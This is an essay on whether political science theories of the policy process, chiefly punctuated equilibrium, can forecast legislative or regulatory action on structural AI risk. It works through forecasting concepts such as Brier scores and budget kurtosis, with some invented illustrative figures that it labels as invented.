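# Can policy process theories predict anything useful about action on structural AI risk?

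## What are policy process theories, and what is structural AI risk?

Policy process theories are political scientists' accounts of how issues reach governments and how governments adopt, change or keep policies. Structural AI risk is risk that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the distribution of power, rather than from a single accident or misuse. The two subjects have separate literatures, but policy process theories become relevant when people who study structural AI risk want a government to act on it and have to decide whom to approach.

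A researcher might have solid evidence that public agencies that buy AI systems to handle casework lose, within a few years, the staff who could overrule those systems. This finding is hypothetical, but plenty of people are in a similar position. She has money for perhaps a year of one person's time. She could brief a legislative committee, answer a regulator's consultation, join a standards body, work through a public-sector union, or take the finding to an international organisation and hope it spreads from there, but she can do only one or two of these properly. She wants to know which of those bodies is likely to act, roughly when, and who there would side with her. If political science can only explain in 2036 why things went as they did in 2028, it won't help her decide how to spend the money.

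Asking AI experts doesn't settle the matter. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025, and let them see one another's ratings and reasons. The five risks they rated most severe include two structural ones, competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states that pushes out unsafe systems) and the centralization of power. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score, and the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from it within five years at 16.6%. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a very wide range, and Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The experts said that developers of general-purpose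 AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies should deal with these risks. That list covers nearly everyone the researcher already had in mind, and it doesn't tell her which of them will act.

### Structural risk, accidents and misuse

The term goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division covers only the last step in a long causal chain, and so suggests only remedies for that step, such as deterring the wrongdoer or training the engineer. By their test, a risk is structural if changing the behaviour of any one person or firm involved would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where asking why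 the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to cause the war and widen it, even though the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's parallel for AI concerns nuclear weapons. If AI lets one state track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to destroy them, the other state may feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

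They also argued that influence runs the other way, from structure to AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They did so because an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was surely both an accident and a structural failure, and one could say the same of most disasters. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defining structural risks as those where structural causes matter especially leaves the category with vague edges. The narrower definition given at the start avoids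 some of this vagueness because it covers only the risk that would remain if every system worked and everyone meant well. Other writers use different labels for much the same ground. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "systemic risks", which include the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that many small improvements in AI could lead people to lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, voting and consumer choice would give people less control over these systems. People would also lose some of the quieter influence they have because the systems need them.

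Structural risk is easier to see with employers and agencies. A firm lets an AI system set prices and choose suppliers because its rivals do and because waiting for a manager costs money. Another firm does the same with hiring. A benefits office with a shrinking budget hands simple claims to AI, and a few years later the hard ones. Each decision makes sense to the person making it, and a manager who refuses mostly loses business to a competitor. After fifteen years, few people can still decide much, and those who want to reverse course find that the staff who knew how to do the work have left. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competitive pressure on firms and agencies is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends harm.

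If the benefits office's software had cut off ten thousand claimants by mistake, that would be an accident, and engineers could fix it. If a minister had told it to refuse claims from districts that voted against him, that would be misuse, and a court could punish him. In the structural case, the software works and the minister is honest, and correcting any one office leaves the rest of the process running. Stopping it requires changing the conditions under which all the firms and offices make decisions. Within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, legislatures, agencies and courts can do that, though regulators often lack the money and skill. Between countries, no authority could impose such conditions.

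Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of gradual decline, Kulveit and colleagues' included, show a society drifting towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops all make things worse, and he sees no reason to leave out the ones that would push back, in which people organise, reinterpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and demand policies. A defender could fairly reply that Kulveit and colleagues are describing where current incentives lead if nobody interferes. The objection still matters to the researcher, because choosing a venue is only worthwhile if some people will resist. Her choice then depends on who they are, when they act and through which institution, which are the things policy process theories study. Jedlička doesn't try to forecast any of these, so she still needs a way to narrow down the possible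 futures his argument adds.

### From a list of stages to causal theories

Textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s described policymaking as a sequence: a problem gets onto the agenda, officials work out options, a legislature adopts one, agencies implement it, and somebody evaluates the result. Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, argued that this model had outlived its usefulness and that political scientists had to replace it, in large part because "it is not a causal theory". It lists the steps but doesn't explain why some problems move past the first one and many others don't, so it doesn't help anyone choose between, for example, a committee and a regulator.

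Sabatier listed four candidates to replace the stages model. One was John Kingdon's 1984 account, in which reform happens during a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood come together. Another was Sabatier's own. Nowlin (2011), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, also describes new theories multiplying as dissatisfaction with the stages model grew.

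Three bodies of work matter most here. The first is punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that most policies barely change for long periods because governments can attend to only a few issues at a time. They also argued that attention occasionally surges and a policy goes through a sudden, large change, called a punctuation.

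Sabatier published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith. In their account, officials, interest groups, researchers and others who share basic beliefs form coalitions, and rival coalitions contest a policy for a decade or more.

Research on policy diffusion is older and has no single founder. Jack Walker in 1969 and Virginia Gray in 1973 studied how new laws spread among the American states, and Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry later wrote the standard accounts. The core idea is that one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it.

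All three still have chapters in the fifth edition of *Theories of the Policy Process*, the field's main handbook. The stages model also has defenders. Howlett and colleagues (2016), writing in the *Australian Journal of Public Administration*, suggest that Kingdon's account and the coalition framework may supplement it rather than replace it, and argue that both need revision before they fit what happens after a government has settled on a policy. That limitation matters to anyone whose best venue is an agency writing rules under an existing law.

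### The vocabulary

The theories share some ideas, and the oldest is bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for the fact that people decide with limited time, information and attention. Cairney (2011) writes in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a chapter of his public policy textbook, that government decision-makers cannot consider every issue at once, so they ignore most and promote a few. An important problem can therefore go unaddressed for years without anyone having decided against acting on it.

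Meanwhile, everyday policy goes on in policy subsystems, each made up of the officials, legislative staff, interest groups, researchers and specialist reporters who regularly deal with one issue. Sabatier's example is American air pollution policy, where the questions included whether the ozone standard should be 0.10 or 0.08 parts per million and what effect tall smokestacks have on pollution. Few legislators can follow such technical questions, so people outside the subsystem take their cues from those inside it, who shape the policy over many years.

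Sabatier reports that participants in a policy subsystem mostly use information to support positions they already hold. A single piece of research rarely sways a major decision, and when it does, it is usually because a source respected by all sides has done excellent work. More often, findings accumulate over a decade or so and slowly change how officials see a problem, as economists' criticisms of airline regulation did. Sabatier was summarising largely American studies from the 1970s and 1980s, but there is no obvious reason the pattern wouldn't apply to AI. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warn that although AI policy is young and its framings are still open, policymakers may start to treat AI experts as another set of interest groups if those experts quarrel in public.

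A venue is a body with authority to decide on an issue, such as a legislature, agency, court or international organisation. Several venues can often claim the same issue, so those who lose in one have a reason to try another, a practice political scientists call venue shopping. Cairney recounts how American environmental groups, unhappy with decisions made by a branch of the federal government, turned to members of Congress who had not dealt with the matter before. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which among other things gave the groups better access to the courts. Venue shopping often proceeds by trial and error, which is a problem for anyone who can try only once.

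An agenda is the list of problems that people in a venue are attending to. Kingdon separated the governmental agenda, the problems that officials are taking seriously, from the decision agenda, the problems up for an active decision. The gap between them can be wide, and structural AI risk is particularly hard to move from the first to the second. Officials may well take the problem seriously, but they need a proposal to vote on, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

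Finally, a veto point is any place in the process where somebody can block a proposal. In the United States, a federal bill can fail in committee or in either chamber, the president can veto it, and a court can strike it down if it becomes law. More veto points generally make existing policy harder to change. A body can be both a venue and a veto point. A court, for example, can give one group a hearing and strike down a law that another group supported.

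### The charge against the theories

Policy theories can be used to diagnose problems, explain policy change and predict outcomes, as Eising notes in *Theories of Policy Formulation*. Critics say the theories above are good at explaining policy change after it happens but bad at predicting outcomes.

Part of the complaint is that the key terms describe change without explaining it. Calling a sudden reform a punctuation, or saying that a window opened, may only restate that the reform happened. Sabatier made a mild version of this criticism in 1991 when he wrote that Kingdon's conditions for an open window needed further analysis. If observers can identify a window only by the law that passed, the concept can't help them predict when one will open.

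It may also be that no outcome could count against punctuated equilibrium theory. If a country goes twenty years without regulating AI, that is equilibrium, and if it then passes a sweeping law in a month, that is a punctuation. Spending the next ten years rewriting the law would fit too, because Baumgartner and Jones allow that a system may not return to equilibrium for a very long time. The advocacy coalition framework has a similar weakness. Sabatier expected major change to come mainly from events outside the subsystem, such as elections or swings in the oil price, and a historian can nearly always find such an event before any reform.

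The theorists also disagree about which variables matter. Early critics of the coalition framework thought it neglected interests in favour of beliefs. If beliefs hold coalitions together, the researcher should look for groups that share her view of what government is for, and if interests do, for groups that lose money or members when agencies automate. Diffusion research raises a similar question about causes, since neighbouring governments may pass similar laws because they copy one another or because the same problem reached them in the same year.

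The theories may still have testable content. The coalition framework claimed that alliances stay much the same for a decade or more, and Sabatier, assessing his own framework, reported in 1991 that its first applications supported this. A claim like that could help the researcher predict who is likely to be on each side of a policy dispute in five years, but not when a vote will happen.

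## What would count as a useful prediction about policy?

Critics who say policy theories can't predict usually mean that nobody can use them to predict which law will pass next and when. That is the hardest kind of prediction to make with them, and whether the failure matters depends on what the researcher needs to know.

### Point, system-level and conditional predictions

A point prediction is a forecast that a specific policy will or will not change by a specific date. In March 2026, the White House published recommendations for a national AI law (cited in Institute for Family Studies, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). One point prediction is that Congress will pass a law along those lines by the end of 2027. Anyone can check this in January 2028 if the forecaster has specified beforehand how closely the law must follow the recommendations.

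A system-level prediction forecasts the overall pattern of policy changes rather than the fate of any one policy. VCU RISE, a research institute at Virginia Commonwealth University, counted 888 AI bills in American state legislatures from 2019 to 2024, including 132 in 2023 and 470 in 2024. One could predict that over the next twenty years the number of AI laws a state passes will usually change little from year to year but occasionally jump, so that very small and very large changes are both more common than in a bell curve. This forecast doesn't specify a state, bill or year, but it would be wrong if most of the changes were medium-sized.

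A conditional prediction is a forecast of what becomes more or less likely if a stated condition holds. Srinivas Parinandi, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy* that between 2018 and 2022 American states were less likely to adopt AI policy when inflation or unemployment rose. A conditional prediction based on this finding is that a state will be less likely to adopt AI policy next year if its unemployment rises than if its unemployment stays flat. Five years that include a pandemic are weak evidence, and the correlation may not be causal.

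A life insurer's actuary can fail at point predictions and succeed at the other kinds. She can't predict whether a particular fifty-year-old smoker will die next year, but she can estimate how many of 100,000 such smokers will die, and she knows that fewer would die if they had quit ten years ago. Her predictions are useful even though she can't say who will die. Similarly, a political scientist might know how often policies change sharply, or what makes a change more likely, and be no better than anyone else at predicting which bill will pass in May. The researcher should still ask which kinds of prediction a political scientist can make, because knowing the overall pattern isn't enough to decide which committee to brief.

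### Clear enough to be proved wrong

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. One of his targets was Alfred Adler's psychology, which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that the first man was proving he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue, so neither man's behaviour could count against the theory. Punctuated equilibrium theory raises the same worry, because it seems to fit both twenty quiet years and a sudden reform. But the forecast about the bell curve is falsifiable, because a large collection of middling changes would contradict it.

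Popper's test is harsh when applied to single forecasts. Every forecast depends on side assumptions, for example about data quality, and a failed forecast may only show that one of these was wrong. Imre Lakatos proposed a gentler test that judges whole research programmes, meaning series of theories that share core assumptions. Supporters may protect the core by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of those come true. When Uranus strayed from the orbit calculated from Newton's laws, Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later tried to explain deviations in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, which nobody ever found.

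Eising reports that by 2007 Sabatier and Christopher Weible had added shocks inside the subsystem and negotiated agreements to the advocacy coalition framework's routes to major policy change. The framework now fits more reforms, but for Lakatos that would count for little unless the additions also helped predict something, such as which disputes will end in a negotiated agreement.

Before anyone can apply either test, a theory has to meet a demand that Sabatier made of policy theorists in 2007, quoted by Eising: "Be clear enough to be proven wrong". Suppose a forecaster uses Kingdon's idea of a favourable political mood to predict that a state will regulate automated benefits decisions once the mood is favourable, and the state does nothing. He can reply that the mood can't have been favourable after all. No observation contradicts him, so the forecast fails Popper's test. Lakatos's test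 doesn't help either, because if he adds that scandals improve the mood, he can confirm this new expectation by reading a better mood into every state that had a scandal. He can fix the problem by writing down, before the outcome is known, that the mood is favourable if, say, at least 60% of respondents to a particular poll want regulation. The poll may be a bad measure of the mood, but it makes it possible to prove the forecast wrong.

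Even with exact measures, a researcher's choices can change how accurate a forecast appears. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) used one simple model to forecast how far Twitter posts would spread, using posts from February 2015 that linked to the 100 most popular websites. They then varied the choices a researcher could reasonably make, such as which posts to drop and how to measure accuracy. Depending on those choices, a researcher could call the forecasts extremely accurate or report that the model left 60% of the variation unexplained.

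Counts of AI bills raise the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker run by the government-relations firm MultiState, lists 635 state bills for 2024, while VCU RISE counted 470. A forecast of more than 500 bills would have been right by the first count and wrong by the second. Hofman and colleagues want researchers to publish their measures and forecasts before looking at the results.

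### Why past cases are weak evidence

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined AI bills from 2018–2022. Of the 181 bills in its data, 27 became law. Suppose, with invented sponsor figures, that a political scientist studies only those 27, finds that 24 had a sponsor on the committee that heard the bill, and concludes that a seat on the committee is the key to success. If 137 of the 154 failed bills also had such a sponsor, the share is 89% in both groups, and the seat doesn't help predict which bills pass. This mistake is easy to make because case studies of policy change usually start from a change that happened. Congress's passage of the National Environmental Policy Act is a famous case of venue shopping, but historians rarely study groups that tried a new venue and failed.

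Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know how something ended tend to think the ending was more likely than it looked beforehand. Someone writing the history of an AI law may remember the hearing that led to it and forget ten similar hearings that led nowhere. Hofman and colleagues point out that people use "understanding" to mean both the feeling of having made sense of something and the ability to account for regularities in the data, and that one can have either without the other.

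The problem remains when researchers use statistics. In-sample fit is how well a model matches the cases used to build it, while an out-of-sample test checks it against other cases. Eight yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there was a scandal or whether one party held both chambers, give 256 possible combinations, more than the 181 bills. A modeller could therefore come close to giving every bill its own explanation. The in-sample fit would be excellent, but it wouldn't show whether the model could predict the outcome of the next bill.

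Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, found researchers in several fields treating a model's good fit to the data it was built on as proof that it could predict. She cites her search with Otto Koppius of 1,072 articles in two leading information systems journals. Only 52 were empirical papers that claimed to predict, and seven of those built or tested their predictions properly.

A forecaster also needs to know a model's inputs in time to make the forecast. Shmueli gives the example of a model that explains this month's airfares by this month's oil price. The explanation may be good, but a forecaster would have to predict next month's oil price before using the model to predict next month's fares. Parinandi's finding about unemployment has the same limitation. To use it for next year, a forecaster has to predict next year's unemployment or find that last year's works nearly as well.

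The obvious out-of-sample test for a model of state AI bills is to build it on data from 2018–2022 and try it on 2023 and 2024. That would be a hard test, since the number of bills more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. In a 2021 paper, Hofman, Watts and several co-authors distinguished forecasting new cases of the same sort from forecasting after conditions have changed or somebody has intervened. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, a summary from Watts's Computational Social Science Lab, notes that models which use causes to forecast situations nobody has yet seen are rare. Unfortunately, a researcher planning an intervention would want that kind of model.

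A true theory can also forecast worse than a crude one. Shmueli shows this with a standard formula for the average squared error of a forecast:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the randomness that would remain even if the model were perfect. Bias is the systematic error from having the wrong model, for example one that omits a real cause. Estimation variance is the error from estimating the size of each effect from a limited number of cases. Leaving out a real but weak cause increases the bias, but the incomplete model forecasts better if this reduces the estimation variance by more. In Shmueli's analysis, this happens when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the causes tend to occur together, or there are few cases. With only 27 successes, a political scientist working on AI laws probably faces all of these conditions. If his theory forecasts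 worse than a simple average, it may still be true, but he should use the average for forecasting.

### Keeping score

Glenn Brier proposed the usual measure of a probability forecast in 1950, for weather forecasts. For each event, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

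A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster has skill if she scores lower than a simple baseline, and the size of the improvement is 1 minus the ratio of her score to the baseline's.

Of the 181 state bills, 27 became law, a base rate of just under 15%. A forecaster who gave every bill a 15% chance would have a squared error of 0.85² = 0.7225 on each of the 27 that became law and 0.15² = 0.0225 on each of the 154 that didn't. These errors add up to about 22.97, for an average score of 0.127. Giving every bill a 50% chance would score 0.25. A theory is useful for forecasting these bills only if forecasts made with it score below 0.127, not just below 0.25.

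Counting correct predictions would be misleading here, because a forecaster who says every bill will fail is right 85% of the time but tells us nothing useful. His Brier score is 0.149, worse than the lazy forecaster's, because he was certain every time and wrong 27 times.

Now suppose a theorist decides that 40 of the bills have an open policy window. He gives each of them a 70% chance of becoming law and each of the other 141 a 5% chance. If 12 of the 40 and 15 of the rest become law, his classification was informative, because bills with a window succeeded nearly three times as often as the others. But he still scores worse than the lazy forecaster, because 70% was far too high.

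| Forecast | Brier score on the 181 bills |
|---|---|
| 50% for every bill | 0.250 |
| 70% with a window, 5% without (invented) | 0.158 |
| 0% for every bill | 0.149 |
| 15% for every bill | 0.127 |
| 30% with a window, 11% without (invented) | 0.120 |

With less confident forecasts of 30% and 11% for the same two groups, he would have beaten the baseline by about 5%. But he could only have known those numbers afterwards, so he would have to test them on new bills before claiming any skill.

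The same objection applies to the baseline, since the 15% comes from the bills it is scored on. The rate seems to hold in later data, though. MultiState reports that nearly 100 of its 635 bills for 2024 became law, and VCU RISE reports that 142 of its nearly 900 bills became law between 2019 and 2024. Both shares are about 16%, even though the two organisations count differently. A forecaster who gave each of MultiState's 2024 bills a 15% chance would have scored about 0.13.

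The timing of a forecast also matters. Hofman and colleagues warn that predicting how far a post will spread is much easier after watching it spread for a while, but that this answers a different question from predicting it in advance. A forecaster who waits until a bill has passed one chamber will score well, but the researcher will already have spent her money.

A low score on its own also doesn't show how much better anyone could do. Hofman and colleagues contrast a world where success depends on the quality of the thing itself with one where it depends mostly on luck and even an ideal forecaster would do little better than guessing the average. Social life may be closer to the second. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) recounts the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data to predict how children's lives would turn out. Their methods varied widely, but their predictions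 were similar, and the models only narrowly beat a simple baseline. How well statistical models and human forecasters predict policy is a separate question, but a score near zero is unrealistic.

### Would it change her choice?

A forecast can beat its baseline and still not help the researcher. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) borrows a distinction between confirmatory prediction, which tests a theory, and applied prediction, which helps someone act. An applied prediction is useful if it would change the researcher's choice of actor or venue.

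Suppose she thinks that a legislative committee has a 15% chance of acting on her finding about agency staff and a regulator has a 10% chance, and that action by either would be worth the same. She plans to brief the committee. If a theorist persuades her that the committee's chance is 25%, she still briefs the committee, but if he persuades her that the regulator's chance is 20%, she goes to the regulator instead. The second forecast is more useful to her because it changes her decision, even if the first is just as accurate. She also needs to know only which body is more likely to act, not the exact chances. The theorist with the policy windows could have helped her choose between two bills, despite his very poor score, because he had put the likelier bills in the right group.

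The decision test isn't enough, because even a baseless prediction might change her choice. She also needs some sign that the theorist's ranking has held up on cases he hadn't seen.

To use a conditional prediction, the researcher also needs to be able to bring about the condition or see it coming. *Algorithmic Approaches* similarly says that anyone using a model of a social system has to ask who would carry out an intervention, and with what resources and information. She can't lower a state's unemployment, but she might use Parinandi's finding to choose between two states if one has just announced large layoffs. A forecast that agencies listen when their own unions complain would be more useful, if true, because she could take her own finding to a union.

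Some political scientists would fairly reply that judging their theories by predictions misses the purpose of their work, which is to understand how governments behave. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities, and cites Darwin's theory of evolution as a scientific advance whose predictive accuracy nobody can test. Conversely, sailors navigated for centuries with Ptolemy's astronomy even though it is wrong. A historian who works out why Congress passed an environmental law in 1969 has learned something even if it doesn't help her predict future laws.

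But once a political scientist advises a researcher to go to a court instead of a committee, he is implicitly making a conditional prediction that the court would probably work better. To support it, he needs to know more than that courts sometimes matter. *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* observes that explanatory research often establishes that a cause has some effect without establishing how large it is or how it combines with other causes. The researcher can pursue only one or two venues, so she needs at least a rough idea of which effect is larger.

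## Can punctuated equilibrium theory say when policy will change?

Punctuated equilibrium theory seems the most likely policy process theory to predict when policy will change, since it is about how a policy can hardly move for decades and then change completely in a year or two. Baumgartner and Jones developed it partly from the history of civilian nuclear power in the United States, which still illustrates well how its parts fit together.

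### How a settled policy comes apart

In the 1950s and most of the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A single congressional committee oversaw the commission, and the committee, the commission and the reactor industry mostly agreed. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly, in which a few institutions control an issue and a widely accepted idea about it keeps everyone else out. They call that idea a policy image, a mix of facts and emotional appeal. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe the early image of nuclear power as one of economic progress and technical expertise. People who saw reactors that way had little reason to question the engineers.

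A policy monopoly resists pressure for change much as a thermostat resists a change in temperature. If someone complained about a reactor's safety, the complaint went to the people who had approved the reactor, and they made a small adjustment or none. Political scientists call this negative feedback. This arrangement also lets specialists handle the thousands of issues that Congress and the president have no time for.

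Around 1970, opponents of nuclear power began to persuade people that it endangered health and the environment. They also took their case to new venues. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to weigh the environmental effects of new plants under the National Environmental Policy Act, which environmental groups had won from Congress two years before. More congressional committees took up the subject, as did states, including California, which restricted new plants in 1976. Each new participant drew more publicity and made it easier for the next to join in, a process called positive feedback. In 1974 Congress passed a law abolishing the commission and giving its promotional and regulatory work to separate agencies, and in 1977 it took away the powers of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. These arrangements outlasted the public's interest in the subject,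 and the theorists would call them a new equilibrium.

The policy monopoly over nuclear power in the United States had already ended when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. American utilities had placed their last reactor orders for about thirty years in 1978. Rising costs and slowing demand for electricity also contributed to the halt in orders, so the change in nuclear power's image doesn't fully explain it. People often say the accident turned America against nuclear power, and *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) lists it as a model case of a focusing event, a sudden event that makes a problem impossible to ignore.

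Pesticides followed a similar course. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, put the turning point in press coverage at 1957, five years before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which usually gets the credit for the reversal. An average of 93% of articles were favourable to pesticides before 1957, and 29% were afterwards.

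Punctuated equilibrium theorists have an explanation for why the famous trigger so often turns out to be late or small. When sand drops slowly onto a pile, most grains do nothing, some cause a small slide, and occasionally one no bigger than the rest brings down half the pile. Baumgartner and colleagues think policy changes are often like this, with a shocking event starting some and a long accumulation of minor events starting others. If they are right, a forecaster can't predict big changes just by waiting for big events.

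A surge of attention may also fail to change policy. Baumgartner and colleagues say an issue must reach the national agenda before a punctuation can happen, but reaching it doesn't guarantee one, because opponents can still weaken or block a reform at the decision stage. Opponents can also use a new venue to weaken earlier gains. Baumgartner and colleagues cite Virginie Guiraudon's work on immigration in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where groups defending immigrants' rights won in national courts and their opponents then went to the European Union and limited the effect of those victories.

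### What the budget figures show

Baumgartner and Jones may have chosen nuclear power and pesticides for their histories because they knew something dramatic had happened there, which is the same weakness as studying only bills that became law. Budgets avoid this problem because a government has to set one every year, whether or not anything interesting is happening. Jones, Baumgartner and James True took 60 categories of American federal spending from fiscal year 1947 onwards, adjusted them for inflation, and calculated each category's annual percentage change.

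Until then, many political scientists had thought of budgeting as incremental. Officials start from last year's figure and adjust it slightly in response to many separate pressures, and the sum of those pressures should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Baumgartner and Jones instead expected many tiny changes, some enormous ones and few in between. The data to 2003 matched their expectation, with a tall, thin peak around small changes and some increases of more than 160% in a single year.

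Statisticians call this shape leptokurtic, and they measure it with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (change − mean)²]²

Kurtosis gives extreme values a lot of weight because it raises deviations from the mean to the fourth power. Suppose a programme's budget changes by 1% in 98 years out of a hundred, rising as often as it falls, and in the other two years rises by 50% once and falls by 50% once. The kurtosis of these changes is about 48. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and one with the same variance would practically never produce a 50% change.

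Kurtosis is unreliable because a single extreme year can dominate it. L-kurtosis is less sensitive to extreme years because it uses the ranked values without raising them to the fourth power. It can't go above 1, and it is 0.123 for a bell curve. Epp and Baumgartner calculated an L-kurtosis of 0.621 for 66 categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2012.

If this pattern comes from the way governments make decisions, it should be stronger where decisions are harder to make. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) tested this on more than 300,000 observations in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*. They compared institutions to the plates of the earth's crust, which friction holds still while pressure builds until they slip. Passing a law requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and usually the president, so there should be more friction in lawmaking than in an election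 or on the stock market, where people simply vote or trade. They expected policy outputs such as laws and budgets to be more punctuated than the inputs governments respond to, and they were, with kurtosis averaging 72 for budgets, 23 for policymaking activities such as hearings and laws, and 6 for elections, share prices and newspaper coverage as a group.

| Annual, daily or election-to-election changes in | Kurtosis |
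|---|---|
| House election results | 3.7 |
| Presidential election results | 5.9 |
| Dow Jones share index | 7.6 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 |
| *New York Times* political stories | 10.2 |
| Laws passed by Congress | 23.8 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 |
| House hearings | 29.3 |
| Federal budget authority | 85.3 |

The order within the groups matches the theory less closely. Hearings score higher than laws, though they should score lower because it is much easier to hold a hearing than to pass a law. But when Jones and colleagues estimated the shape of the tails directly, which they considered more accurate, laws were more punctuated than hearings, as they had expected. They also found that the jumps are larger when governments take on new work than when they withdraw from old work. That fits the friction account reasonably well, because the people who benefit from a programme will fight to keep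 it.

However, Jones and colleagues admit that fads and bandwagons also produce fat tails, and that their method is poor at ruling out rival causes. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) points out that a fat-tailed output is evidence of friction only if the inputs follow a bell curve, which they may not if some periods are more turbulent than others. The paper gives an example from a major opinion survey whose variance changed over time.

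For example, suppose the problems reaching a government follow a bell curve every year, but the curve is five times as wide in the turbulent half of the years as in the calm half. Pooled together, the problems have a kurtosis of about 5.6, and so would the policies of a government that responded to each one in exact proportion. That is close to the average for the input group, so turbulence might account for those figures. Budgets are harder to explain this way. With only two kinds of year, kurtosis could reach 85 only if the turbulent years made up less than 4% of the total, and the problems themselves would then be rather punctuated.

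The friction finding, if it holds, still suggests that a legislature will go longer without changing policy than a body that can act alone, and will make larger changes when it does act. *Measuring the stasis*, an article on party polarisation in the United States, adds that polarisation makes the periods of stability longer and the punctuations rarer. This implies a longer wait for change in Congress than the record since 1947 would suggest, but nobody can use it to predict the year.

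### Why the pattern doesn't give a date

Baumgartner and Jones agree, writing with True in the 2006 version of their handbook chapter that accurate predictions will be limited to the whole system because "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". Forecasts for a single issue will work as long as the issue stays quiet and fail when a punctuation occurs. Jones and colleagues make the same point about earthquakes, whose sizes follow a well-established pattern although nobody can predict a particular one.

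A theory can be right about a policy system as a whole and nearly useless for predicting change on a particular issue. Suppose that 5% of issue-years (one issue observed for one year) are punctuations, and that issue-years are independent of each other. The chance that a particular issue has at least one punctuation in the next five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chance that at least one of 60 issues has one next year is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A forecaster who says that some American policy will change drastically next year will almost certainly be right, but can say of a particular policy only that it probably won't change, which doesn't require the theory.

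The answer also depends on the assumed 5%. Epp and Baumgartner count the largest 10% of increases and the largest 10% of cuts as punctuations, which makes the share 20% by definition. An earlier paper by Jones, Baumgartner and True counted increases of more than 20% and cuts of more than 15%.

| Share of issue-years that are punctuations | Chance for one issue within five years | Chance for at least one of 60 issues in one year |
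|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99.9% |

Real punctuations aren't independent, either. Epp and Baumgartner found that 49% of them were reversed by at least 10% within a year, and 28% by at least half. Spending on disaster relief jumps after a hurricane and falls when the repairs are done, while spending on space flight rose sharply for the Apollo missions and never returned to its earlier level. Only the space budget looks like the change of outlook that Baumgartner and Jones had in mind, but both series add cases to the fat tails.

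Attention might help narrow down when policy will change, since the theorists regard it as a precondition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an issue gets a surge of attention in 30% of years, that punctuations happen in 5% of years, and that 90% of punctuations happen during a surge. The chance of a punctuation is then 15% in a year with a surge and 0.7% in a year without one. This would be a useful conditional prediction. The researcher still wouldn't know when policy will change, but she would know that a punctuation is very unlikely in a year without a surge, and in such a year she might save her money or spend it on drawing attention to the issue.

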